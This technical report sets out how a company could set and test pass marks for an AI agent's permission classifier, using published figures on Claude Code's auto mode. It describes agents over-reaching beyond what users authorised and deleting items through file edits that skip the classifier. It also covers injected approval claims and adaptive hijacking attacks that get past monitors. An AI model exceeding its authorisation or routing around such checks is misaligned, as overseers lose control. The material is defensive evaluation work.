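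The software developer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on auto mode's new default, reached a similar view. He accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather work out how to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, because the latest models have proved good at finding ways through firewalls.

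Safeguards placed before the classifier help only if they stop dangerous actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because some file edits skip the classifier. In Ostrey's calculation, every dangerous action that skips the classifier counts as a miss.

### When safeguards fail together

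Multiplying 10% by 17% assumes independence, meaning that the classifier misses the same share of the dangerous actions that get past the rules as it does of dangerous actions in general. This is often false, because rules tend to catch blatant cases, such as a command to wipe a whole disk, which the classifier would also have caught. The actions that get past the rules are subtler, so the classifier is likely to miss a larger share of them.

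The possible error is large. On its own, the classifier would miss 204 of Ostrey's 1,200 dangerous actions. Only 120 get past the rules, but in the worst case all 120 are among those 204. The classifier would then catch none of them, and Ostrey would have six serious incidents a year instead of one. Ostrey can avoid this error by measuring the classifier's miss rate on actions that have already passed the rules.

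Two safeguards can also fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Pepperl+Fuchs' *Functional Safety in the Process Industry* defines this as one or more events that cause two or more separate channels to fail, and with them the whole system. At Ostrey, someone might label a live server as a test machine in the asset register. If the deny rules and the classifier's policy both rely on that register, both will allow an agent to delete the server. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account could also weaken the rules, the classifier and the backups together. Before multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards, Ostrey should ask what single mistake would defeat both.

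### The comparison with industrial safety

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems do nearly the same calculation. Their main standard is IEC 61508, which covers safety systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts. According to Ladkin (2008), Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses it to judge whether a company has reduced risk "as low as reasonably practicable", as English law requires.

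In the standard, a *demand* is an occasion when a safety system must act. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that the required probability of failure on demand is the tolerable rate of hazardous events divided by the rate of demands. Ostrey tolerates one incident a year and has 60 serious demands a year, so the required probability is again 1/60.

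Engineers often divide 1 by this probability and call the result the *risk-reduction factor*, according to Analog Devices' *Hardware Reliability Metrics*. A 17% miss rate gives 1/0.17, or about 6, which means the classifier cuts serious incidents to about a sixth. Ostrey's pass mark gives 60. The standard's lowest grade, safety integrity level 1, covers factors from 10 to 100. A classifier with a 17% miss rate therefore falls below the lowest grade, while one that met Ostrey's pass mark would seem to reach it.

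That scale doesn't apply to Ostrey's classifier, because it is for systems that face no more than one demand a year, and the classifier faces more than one serious demand a week. For systems that have to act more often, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour. Intertek (2026) reproduces both scales. Level 1 on the hourly scale requires fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours, or roughly one in 11 years. If every serious miss counts as a failure, Ostrey's one a year is about 11 times the limit.

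A more basic problem is that these measures concern random hardware faults, such as a valve that corrodes and sticks. Periodic tests find such faults so that someone can repair them, and *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) notes that the calculation gives credit for these tests. A classifier misses a command because of how the command and the conversation are worded, so it will tend to miss the same command again, and rerunning an earlier test doesn't fix this.

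Unlike a valve, a classifier also faces attackers, who can reword a request until the classifier allows it. Its average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how often it will fail under attack. When Ray added a short phrase claiming an administrator's approval, the miss rates of 8 out of 11 models rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Ostrey can use the risk-reduction factor to compare safeguards, but it shouldn't claim a safety integrity level for its classifier.

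### Limits on false blocks and missing answers

A limit on missed violations needs a limit on false blocks beside it, because a classifier that blocks every action misses no violations. Ray ran into this problem while tuning 23 models to miss no more than 5% of policy violations. With the small set of examples available, the tuning method could meet that target only by making every model block everything. At a looser target of 10%, one model missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate requests. The industrial safety equivalent of the false-block rate is the spurious trip rate, which Lundteigen and Rausand list among the standard measures in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*.

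Ostrey can set its limit on false blocks by how many its staff will tolerate. If it has 40 engineers who each work 20 days a month and can tolerate one false block a day, the limit is 800 a month, or 0.8% of the 99,900 legitimate actions. Anthropic's full classifier, with a false-block rate of 0.4%, would produce about 400 a month. Its first stage alone would produce nearly 8,500, or more than ten per engineer per day.

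People who face that many interruptions turn the check off. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a permission prompt, according to Anthropic. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. One user had permanently approved launching a second copy of Codex with its own safeguards off.

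The damage shows up in the same formula. Suppose Ostrey's classifier meets the 1.7% pass mark, but engineers switch it off for a tenth of their work. If that tenth is as dangerous as the rest, the real miss rate is

0.9 × 1.7% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.5%,

and Ostrey has about seven serious incidents a year. A stricter classifier that drives away one user in ten is worse than a laxer one that everybody keeps on. Ostrey can prevent some of this by locking the setting, though engineers may then run their agents elsewhere.

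Unusable verdicts need a separate limit, and their effect depends on whether the software then allows the action (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed). Suppose the classifier gives no readable answer for 1% of actions. If the software fails open, those actions run unchecked and add 0.6 serious incidents a year, more than half of what the directors allowed. If it fails closed, it stops 1,000 actions a month, more than all the false blocks combined. A limit of 0.1% reduces those figures to 0.06 incidents a year or 100 stopped actions a month.

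Yan's prototype refers the action to a person when the model's output is invalid or the service fails, which is safe only if that person reviews the action carefully.

### Human approval as the standard to beat

For most organisations, the alternative to a classifier is a permission prompt, so a classifier's pass mark should include doing better than the people who now answer those prompts. That standard may be easy to meet. Anthropic reported that users were approving 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code by August, up from 93%. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most requests are harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they can be critical when they stop to read.

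People who see the same prompt repeatedly stop examining it, a problem usually called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, both described it as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so practitioners are probably less careful than this suggests. However, three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, the requests that matter most for Ostrey's pass mark.

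Being careful with code doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% often approve at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a gap small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%), even after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much each person used agents. The sample doesn't represent developers in general, but the results don't support the idea that a warning email will fix the problem.

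Reviewers can lack information as well as attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files. A prompt to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, so a careful engineer could read every word of the prompt and still approve something destructive.

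### Anthropic's test of people against auto mode

For the largest direct comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

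| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so adding a person who clicks through prompts catches almost nothing that auto mode misses.

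The table also shows that the independence assumption fails. People refused 13.6% of all the commands. If their mistakes were independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they refused only 6. People seem to have been more likely to wrongly allow a command if auto mode had wrongly allowed it too.

The results also show fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This gives some support to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), which simulates a reviewer who is perfect at first and makes more mistakes after a certain number of requests. With that number set at 25, the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous actions when all 125 test actions were sent for review. When only about two-thirds were sent, 42% of the dangerous actions got through. The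 simulated result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, but it is still a reason for Ostrey to limit how often its classifier may ask a person.

The 13.6% may not fully apply to Ostrey, because the testers were guarding a disposable environment and a wrong approval would have had no consequences for them. An engineer who would have to restore a database after a mistake has more reason to read the prompt. Yan's experiment shows how much the setting matters. Its 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request. They saw far fewer prompts than a programmer does, in a session of about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the prompts deserved a refusal.

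Yan's study also included a group in which a model decided which actions needed a person's approval. The model referred all seven excessive actions to people, who approved 46% of them. So when Ostrey tests a classifier that can ask a person, it shouldn't count every "ask" as stopping an excessive action.

Auto mode's 89% also has limits. The commands were clearly dangerous and someone had inserted them into the session, so the user's request probably contained nothing resembling consent. Real overeager actions often do follow a request that resembles consent, and auto mode caught 83% of those in Anthropic's March test. Anthropic also designed the comparison and sells the product. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these limits to account for, but the exact numbers apply only to this setting.

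### The flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

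This evidence is more realistic than the experiment but harder to interpret, because users chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on production systems, where the same mistake does more damage. In that case, the difference would be due to the kind of work they were doing rather than the safeguard.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, with 100 flagged in manual mode and 300 in auto mode, about 6 of the flagged manual sessions and 7 of the flagged auto sessions would be seriously harmful. Auto mode would then have more seriously harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the flagging rates or the number of sessions, so this possibility can't be ruled out.

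Another doubt is that the 2.4% may be too low because a model did the grading. The grader had to decide whether the user had explicitly asked for an action, and auto mode's own classifier makes most of its mistakes on a very similar question. If the two models are lenient in the same way, the grader would have missed some of the harm that auto mode let through. Having people grade a sample without knowing which mode each session used would help settle this. For now, the comparison only weakly supports the experiment's finding and should not be used to set a pass mark.

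### Better than clicking, or good enough for production

Anthropic says it set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. On the evidence above, it very probably is. Ostrey's directors instead asked whether serious incidents would stay at or below one a year. With 60 serious attempts a year, people who catch 13.6% would let through about 52, and a classifier that catches 89% would let through between 6 and 7. The classifier would be a large improvement but would still fail the directors' pass mark.

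Anthropic made the same distinction in March. It called auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had turned prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action, and said it was no replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. For Ostrey, this means the classifier can take over the routine prompts that engineers already click through, but can't yet replace the second engineer who reads each change to the production database.

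Ostrey can also use the figure of 52 to check its assumptions. If its engineers had spent a year approving prompts as inattentively as the testers did, the company would have had a serious incident every week and noticed most of them. If it had only two, then dangerous actions are rarer than it assumed, fewer of them do serious harm, or its engineers pay more attention. Any of these would change the calculation, so Ostrey should go through its incident records before settling on the numbers. It should also allow for incidents that nobody detected, such as a leak of customer data.

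With the assumptions left as they are, Ostrey's sheet would read:

| Measure | Pass mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on full-review actions, with no other safeguard | At most 1 in 60 | One serious incident a year |
| The same, if rules have been shown to stop 90% of these actions first | At most 1 in 6 of those that get past the rules | One serious incident a year |
| False-block rate | At most 0.8% | One per engineer per working day |
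| Unusable verdicts | At most 0.1% of actions | 0.06 extra incidents a year, or 100 stopped actions a month |
| Comparison with people | Catches more than Ostrey's own engineers do on the same actions | No loss of safety where the classifier replaces a prompt |

The sheet should also state what happens if the classifier falls short. For production records, either a person keeps approving each deletion or the agent loses its delete rights. If Ostrey later finds that an assumption was wrong (its agents might attempt half as many dangerous actions as it thought), it can recalculate the pass mark, but it should record the reason and retest the classifier on new cases.

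## Measuring missed and wrongly blocked actions

Ostrey now needs a test that can show whether the classifier reaches the results required in the company's sheet. The two error rates need different samples. Legitimate actions are plentiful, so a random sample is enough to measure false blocks. Dangerous actions are so rare that Ostrey has to search for real ones and then write many more itself.

### Collecting the cases

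To estimate the false-block rate, Ostrey draws a random sample of the actions that its rules would pass to the classifier. The sample should cover every team and several weeks, because an agent may move a database one week and write documentation the next. Suppose Ostrey draws 3,000 actions and the classifier blocks 15. Someone then has to examine only those 15, because the few dangerous actions among the other 2,985 would barely change the rate. If 12 of the 15 were legitimate, the false-block rate is about 12 in 3,000, or 0.4%.

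The same sample is nearly useless for measuring how often the classifier misses dangerous actions. At Ostrey's base rate, about 3 of the 3,000 actions are dangerous, and someone would have to read all the allowed actions to find any that the classifier missed. Finding 180 dangerous actions this way would mean reading about 180,000 actions.

So Ostrey has to look for dangerous actions in incident reports, restores from backup, changes that someone reversed the same day, and requests that engineers refused at a permission prompt. Anthropic found its 52 real overeager actions in a similar way, from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

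A collection like this contains only the cases people noticed. If an agent copied too many customer records and nobody saw, that case is missing, and such cases may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Adding actions blocked by a classifier already in use doesn't help measure its misses, because it caught all of those actions.

Synthetic cases can fill gaps left by real ones. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send data out of a company, such as posting sensitive files to a website or hiding a password in a web address, and disguised many of them. Auto mode missed 5.7% of these, compared with 17% of the real overeager actions. The two sets contain different kinds of danger, so this doesn't prove that synthetic cases are easier in general. But pooling them would give a miss rate of about 6%, which would almost entirely reflect the synthetic set. Ostrey should therefore report results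 separately for real and synthetic cases, and for each kind of full-review action.

An organization's synthetic test cases should use its own tools, file names and policy. Many should include a request that sounds like permission but doesn't cover the action, because most of the misses Anthropic examined occurred in such cases.

### Labelling the actions

People who did not build the classifier should use the written policy to label each case as dangerous or not. They shouldn't see the classifier's verdict, which could sway them. They do need to see everything that shows who owned the job or file, even if the classifier never receives it, because a deletion does the same damage whether or not the classifier had enough information to block it.

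Because dangerous actions are so rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can badly distort the measured miss rate. Suppose Ostrey labels 10,000 random actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The labellers find all 10 but also mark 0.5% of the legitimate actions as dangerous, which adds about 50 wrong labels. The classifier correctly allows nearly all of those 50 and wrongly allows one or two of the 10 dangerous actions. The test then counts about 51 misses out of 60 actions labelled dangerous, a miss rate of roughly 86%, when the classifier's true rate is 17%. A second person should check every "dangerous" label, and a third should check any disagreement.

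For *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three people with security experience independently labeled 200 cases and all agreed on 186. Discussion of the other 14 changed the majority label in 3. In two cases, the label still depended on how one interpreted the rule about who could issue an approval, so Jing and colleagues also calculated their results without them. Ostrey can do the same with its own unclear cases, provided it decides which to exclude before seeing which ones the classifier got wrong.

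A model can do the first round of labelling if people check its work. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the independent test of auto mode, used Claude Opus to label 253 actions, and a person relabelled a random sample of 50. The two agreed on 44. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be from about 76% to 94%.

### The same operation, with and without permission

A classifier can score well on a badly designed test just by learning which commands look dangerous. Jing and colleagues built the AuthorizationPairs benchmark, which prevents this. Each of its 50 scenarios describes one operation, such as a refund, in four situations. In two of them the evidence gives permission, for instance through an active delegation, and in the other two it doesn't, perhaps because someone has withdrawn the delegation. The operation is the same in all four, including the amount and the recipient,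 so a classifier that always blocks refunds gets half the answers wrong.

The main test used 40 scenarios, giving 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests. The software carried out the requested operation in a local environment only when a reviewer answered "allow". A separate check then confirmed the effect, for example by reading the account balance.

With Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B model as the reviewer, Jing and colleagues changed the form of the answer and kept the evidence the same:

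| Form of the answer | Forbidden operations that ran (of 80) | Lawful operations that ran (of 80) | Unusable verdicts (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 5 | 60 | 0 |
| Decision with findings and evidence | 0 | 10 | 125 |
| The same, with software enforcing the format | 0 | 71 | 0 |

In the middle row, all 80 forbidden requests were blocked, but the reviewer correctly refused only 22 of them. The software blocked the other 58 because it couldn't read the reviewer's answers, and it blocked most of the lawful requests for the same reason. Counting only the forbidden requests would make this result look perfect. In three repeated runs, 117 to 124 of the 160 answers were unusable, and a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, still produced 48 to 50 unusable answers.

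Enforcing the format solved that problem but also changed the decisions. Compared with the decision-only version, 13 more lawful requests went through, but 2 that had worked before failed: a refund within an agreed limit and a handover between clinical staff. A total would show only a net gain of 11, so Ostrey should list the routine requests that must always work, such as sending the day's addresses to its mapping service, and check each one individually.

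Jing and colleagues also tested whether a second reviewer helps. They used 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two access-control programs that calculate the right answer themselves. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved 1 of the 448 forbidden requests and approved 757 of the 767 lawful ones. They then required a second approval from Safeguard, an OpenAI model that checks material against a written policy. Safeguard removed the single wrong approval but also vetoed 171 lawful requests, which raised the share of lawful requests that failed from about 1% to 24%.

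Adding a second reviewer sometimes gives a better trade-off. When Qwen3.5-27B checked the approvals of the much weaker 9B model, it caught 260 of the 261 wrong ones and blocked only 8 lawful requests. The benefit depends on how many of the first reviewer's errors the second one catches, and Ostrey can learn that only by testing the two together.

Safeguard had answered all 160 requests in the first test correctly. A perfect score on one set of cases was therefore weak evidence of accuracy on a set with different policies. The benchmark also has limits. Jing and colleagues drafted the scenarios with AI help, and the public examples may have been in the models' training data. Each case is also a single decision with the relevant evidence supplied, whereas a classifier monitoring a long session often has to decide without that evidence.

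### Scores from text-safety tests

Vendors may offer results from tests of how well a model detects harmful text, such as threats or instructions for making weapons. These results are a poor guide to how well the model judges agents' actions, because an action such as an unauthorised refund contains no offensive words. In the AuthorizationPairs test, a text-safety model called Qwen3Guard allowed every lawful operation, but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

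*StepGuard* (2026), which introduces a safety model for agents, also reports that text-oriented models generally struggle when the answer depends on tool use and earlier steps. Training on agents' behaviour doesn't always help with single actions. One model trained this way became better than its base model at judging whole sessions but worse at judging individual steps. Ostrey's classifier must decide before each step runs, and a vendor's score for whole sessions doesn't measure how well it would do that.

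Ray tested whether models' risk scores depend on who gave an instruction. Each of his 123 pairs had the same action and instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score about 97% of the time. One with 3 billion did so 56% of the time, and the smallest was at chance. Ostrey could build similar pairs from its own logs with little effort, since only the source of the instruction has to change.

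### Freezing the configuration and choosing a threshold

Before the final test, Ostrey freezes everything that can change a verdict: the classifier's model version, the policy, the permission rules, the context the classifier receives, the time limit, the code that reads the classifier's answer, and how an unusable answer is handled. The agent's model belongs on the list too, because a different model would propose different actions.

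Ostrey controls only some of this when it uses a vendor's classifier. Anthropic lets customers change three parts of auto mode's instructions (what counts as trusted, what to block, and which exceptions to allow) and keeps the rest the same for everyone. In the March version, the classifier trusted only the current code repository by default. If Ostrey tested those defaults, uploads to its own cloud storage could count as leaks, and the false-block rate would be for a configuration nobody intends to use. Ostrey should fill in the three parts before testing and record the product version with the results.

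A frozen model can still give different answers to the same request. When Jing and colleagues ran the decision-only reviewer three times on the same requests, with some randomness in its answers, it allowed 3, 0 and 14 forbidden operations. Ostrey should run each case several times. If any run allows a dangerous action, the cautious choice is to count that case as a miss.

Ostrey also splits its cases into a development set, for adjusting the classifier, and a held-out set, for the reported result. It should keep all the actions from one incident in the same set, or the held-out set will contain near-copies of cases used to adjust the classifier. Anthropic's 17% doesn't come from such a split. The company tuned the first stage on its collection of real overeager actions and used the same collection to compare options for what information to give the classifier, so the published figure may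 make the classifier look somewhat better than it is.

Some classifiers return a risk score, and the owner chooses the threshold above which they block. (Auto mode gives customers only the verdict.) Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, describe a way to set the threshold from legitimate examples alone, which suits a company that has few dangerous ones. Ostrey would freeze the classifier, score 2,000 legitimate actions that it had not used for anything else, and calculate for each new action

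*p* = (1 + number of the 2,000 that scored at least as high) / 2,001.

It then blocks the action if *p* is no greater than the false-block limit. At Ostrey's limit of 0.8%, it blocks only when at most 15 of the 2,000 legitimate actions scored at least as high as the new one. If new legitimate actions come from the same mix as the 2,000, it will block no more than 0.8% of them on average. With fewer than 124 legitimate examples, *p* could never be small enough, so the classifier would block nothing.

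The method gives no such assurance about misses, which can rise sharply. Bista and colleagues tested it on detecting phishing and spam emails, with a false-alarm limit of 1%. A threshold chosen in the ordinary way for Claude Sonnet 4 falsely flagged 4% of legitimate emails and missed 6.2% of the bad ones. The new method cut false alarms to 0.8% but doubled misses to 12.5%. For GPT-4o, misses rose from 11.3% to 43.6%.

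GPT-4o's miss rate rose so much because it used only ten different scores. With so few scores, moving the threshold to exclude a few good emails also excludes many bad ones. Averaging three runs gave finer scores and brought misses down to 26.8%, with false alarms at 0.5%. These figures can't be assumed to hold for agents' actions, but they show that Ostrey needs to check the miss rate again after fixing the false-block rate. If no threshold meets both pass marks, the classifier fails.

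The assumption that new actions resemble the examples may also be wrong. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce what it would normally refuse. They set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. One detector then flagged about 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the chat model it protected. If Ostrey's rate of false blocks rose by the same factor, 800 false blocks a month would become roughly 1,900 to 4,400.

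Setting the threshold on real prompts instead controlled the false alarms, but showed that the detectors missed most attacks of some kinds. A detector could miss these attacks and still score well on AUROC, a common single score for how well a detector ranks bad cases above good ones across all thresholds.

### How many cases are enough

A rate measured on a sample is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how far off it might be. Anthropic's 17% miss rate on 52 cases corresponds to 9 misses and has a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. With 60 serious attempts a year, Ostrey's incident formula then gives between 6 and 18 serious incidents. The 0.4% false-block rate is far more certain because it comes from 10,000 actions, and its interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%.

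Anthropic reports a 6.6% miss rate for the first stage, but no whole number of misses out of 52 gives that figure. Three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. The company may have averaged several runs, but its post doesn't explain, and nobody can calculate a proper confidence interval without the number of misses.

A test without a single miss also leaves uncertainty. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives approximately

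*m* = 3/*n*.

After 52 cases without a miss, the true miss rate could still be nearly 6%. To show a rate below Ostrey's pass mark of 1 in 60, or 1.7%, the company needs about 180 cases without a miss. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* gives a much larger example for false blocks.

In that 2026 paper, a security gate produced no false blocks in 10,000 samples. The paper reports an upper limit of 0.038% on the false-block rate, slightly above the 0.03% given by 3/*n*, because it uses a stricter formula.

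If the classifier does miss some cases, Ostrey needs more of them to show the same thing:

| Misses in the test | Cases needed to show a miss rate below 1 in 60 | Cases needed to show a miss rate below 1 in 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 179 | 17 |
| 1 | 283 | 27 |
| 2 | 376 | 36 |
| 3 | 463 | 45 |

The right-hand column is for actions that got past rules shown to stop the other 90%.

Ostrey has to choose a row before testing. If it starts with 179 cases, sees a miss, and keeps adding cases until the result is a pass, it gives a bad classifier several chances. The smallest test is also more likely to fail a good classifier. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5%, well inside the pass mark, would get through 179 cases without a miss only about 41% of the time. With 463 cases and three misses allowed, it would pass about 80% of the time.

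An observed miss rate below the pass mark doesn't establish that the true rate is below it. Six misses in 463 cases is 1.3%, but the upper confidence limit is about 2.6%, so the true rate could easily be above 1.7%.

All of this assumes that the cases are independent, and synthetic cases often aren't. If Ostrey writes 45 situations and rewords each four times, the classifier may get all four versions right or all four wrong. The 180 cases then carry little more information than 45, and the upper limit after a clean test is closer to 6.7% than to 1.7%. The 10,000 samples behind the 0.038% figure came from templates, and the paper says this run can't show how the gate performs on material it wasn't tuned for. Jing and colleagues accounted for this problem by treating each scenario, with its four situations, as one unit in their statistics.

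Real cases would avoid some of these difficulties, but Ostrey expects only 60 serious attempts a year, so collecting the 180 it needs would take three years. Good rules would reduce the number of cases needed to 17, but would also reduce the number available to about 6 a year. Either way, Ostrey would need about three years without a serious incident to show from real cases alone that such incidents stay below one a year. It will therefore have to rely mostly on synthetic cases, and the quality of its result will depend on how closely they resemble real ones.

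### Actions that never reach the classifier

*Coverage* is the share of relevant actions that the classifier gets to judge. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the independent test of auto mode, shows how much coverage matters. The test used 128 requests for four routine jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling stale computing jobs, restarting unhealthy services and deleting old stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they might cover and how risky the environment was. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", while similar jobs for other tickets sit in the same list. A fixed rule based on ticket, owner and environment determined which items the user had authorised.

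Claude Sonnet 4.6 then carried out the requests in isolated containers with auto mode on. It attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode failed to block 115 of the 142, or 81%.

| | Over-reaching, blocked | Over-reaching, ran | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
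| Skipped the classifier | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

The classifier never checked the 51 actions in the middle row, so it didn't misjudge them. They were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in that folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the list instead, which had the same effect. It wasn't trying to evade the check. Of the 51 cases, 49 came from the task of deleting stored files.

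Anthropic exempts such edits because of version control, which protects source code but not a file that another program immediately reads and acts on. The exemption still applied in the autumn. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tested version 2.1.288 of Claude Code, notes that file operations already allowed inside the working folder skip the classifier.

The other 64 are real classifier errors. The classifier allowed 70% of the 91 over-reaching actions it judged. It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it judged, or 32%. Sending every file edit to the classifier would therefore not have solved the problem.

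If *u* is the share of dangerous actions that skip the classifier and *m* is its miss rate on the rest, the total miss rate is

*u* + (1 − *u*)*m*.

Here that is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.70, which gives the 81%. If more than 1 in 60 of Ostrey's serious dangerous actions skip the classifier, even a perfect classifier fails the pass mark, and testing the classifier alone would not reveal the failure.

To measure coverage, Ostrey needs a record of changes that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as the logs of its databases, file systems and cloud accounts. It looks for the classifier's verdict on each change an agent made. If a change has no verdict, it skipped the classifier, and Ostrey can move the affected files out of the project folder, write a rule that protects them, or take away the agent's access.

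### Why the results for auto mode differ so much

As the researchers acknowledge, their 81% doesn't refute Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's figure covers actions that went too far during its employees' ordinary work and that somebody noticed. The stress test deliberately used requests with unclear limits and placed forbidden items next to permitted ones. It also counted actions that skipped the classifier. Anthropic's two other tests, with synthetic data leaks and with the planted commands from its study of human approval, measured something different from both figures.

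| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands planted in sessions | 1,053 | 11% | 9% to 13% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Ambiguous requests, including actions that skipped the classifier | 142 | 81% | 74% to 87% |

The intervals account for chance within each test but not for the differences between kinds of case, which are far larger. The mix of cases affects the miss rate even within the stress test, where 84 of the 142 over-reaching actions came from the job of deleting stored files. Without that job, the miss rate would have been 64%.

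None of the four figures is a forecast for Ostrey, whose miss rate depends on how its engineers phrase requests and where its important files sit. Suppose a fifth of its dangerous actions resembled the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's real cases. The combined miss rate would be

0.2 × 81% + 0.8 × 17% = 30%.

Ostrey can check the one-fifth figure by reading a few hundred of its engineers' requests and counting those with an unclear target. It can also run its own stress test. The researchers' 127 completed sessions cost about $16 in model use and took just over six hours. Most of the work is writing requests for which the policy gives a definite answer. If engineers struggle to decide what the policy says about "clean up the old delivery records", they will have found a gap in it before an agent encounters it.

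## Testing against attackers and by outside evaluators

Ostrey's tests so far measure how the classifier handles mistakes that agents make during ordinary work. A miss rate suits those mistakes because nobody selects them to get past the classifier, as an attacker would. Suppose the classifier misses 7 out of 100 wordings of a malicious instruction. An attacker who tries all 100 can then use only the 7 that work, and the classifier will miss close to 100% of those attacks. Repeated blocks at Ostrey might attract attention, but an attacker can test wordings elsewhere, since anyone can install Claude Code or Codex.

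Ostrey therefore can't put a 7% miss rate from an attack test into its formula for serious incidents. It needs to know how much skill and time it would take to find an attack that works, and how much damage that attack would cause.

### What happens when attackers adapt

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measures how much attackers gain by adapting. CAISI planted malicious instructions in material that an agent would read while doing tasks in a simulated office. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the best existing attack hijacked it 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for that model, which succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had set aside. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and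 messaging settings, so an outsider may not need to know much about Ostrey's systems to attack them.

Attackers also succeed more often when they can retry. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The actual rate was lower because success rates differed widely between tasks, so Ostrey also needs a separate result for each kind of harm in this testing.

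That model is old, but newer research has found the same gap between fixed and adapted attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of 12 defences against malicious prompts withstood strong attackers who adapted to them. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed attack succeeded in none. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that some of the defences that did best on fixed tests let through up to 50% of attacks once the attacker could see the results and revise the attack.

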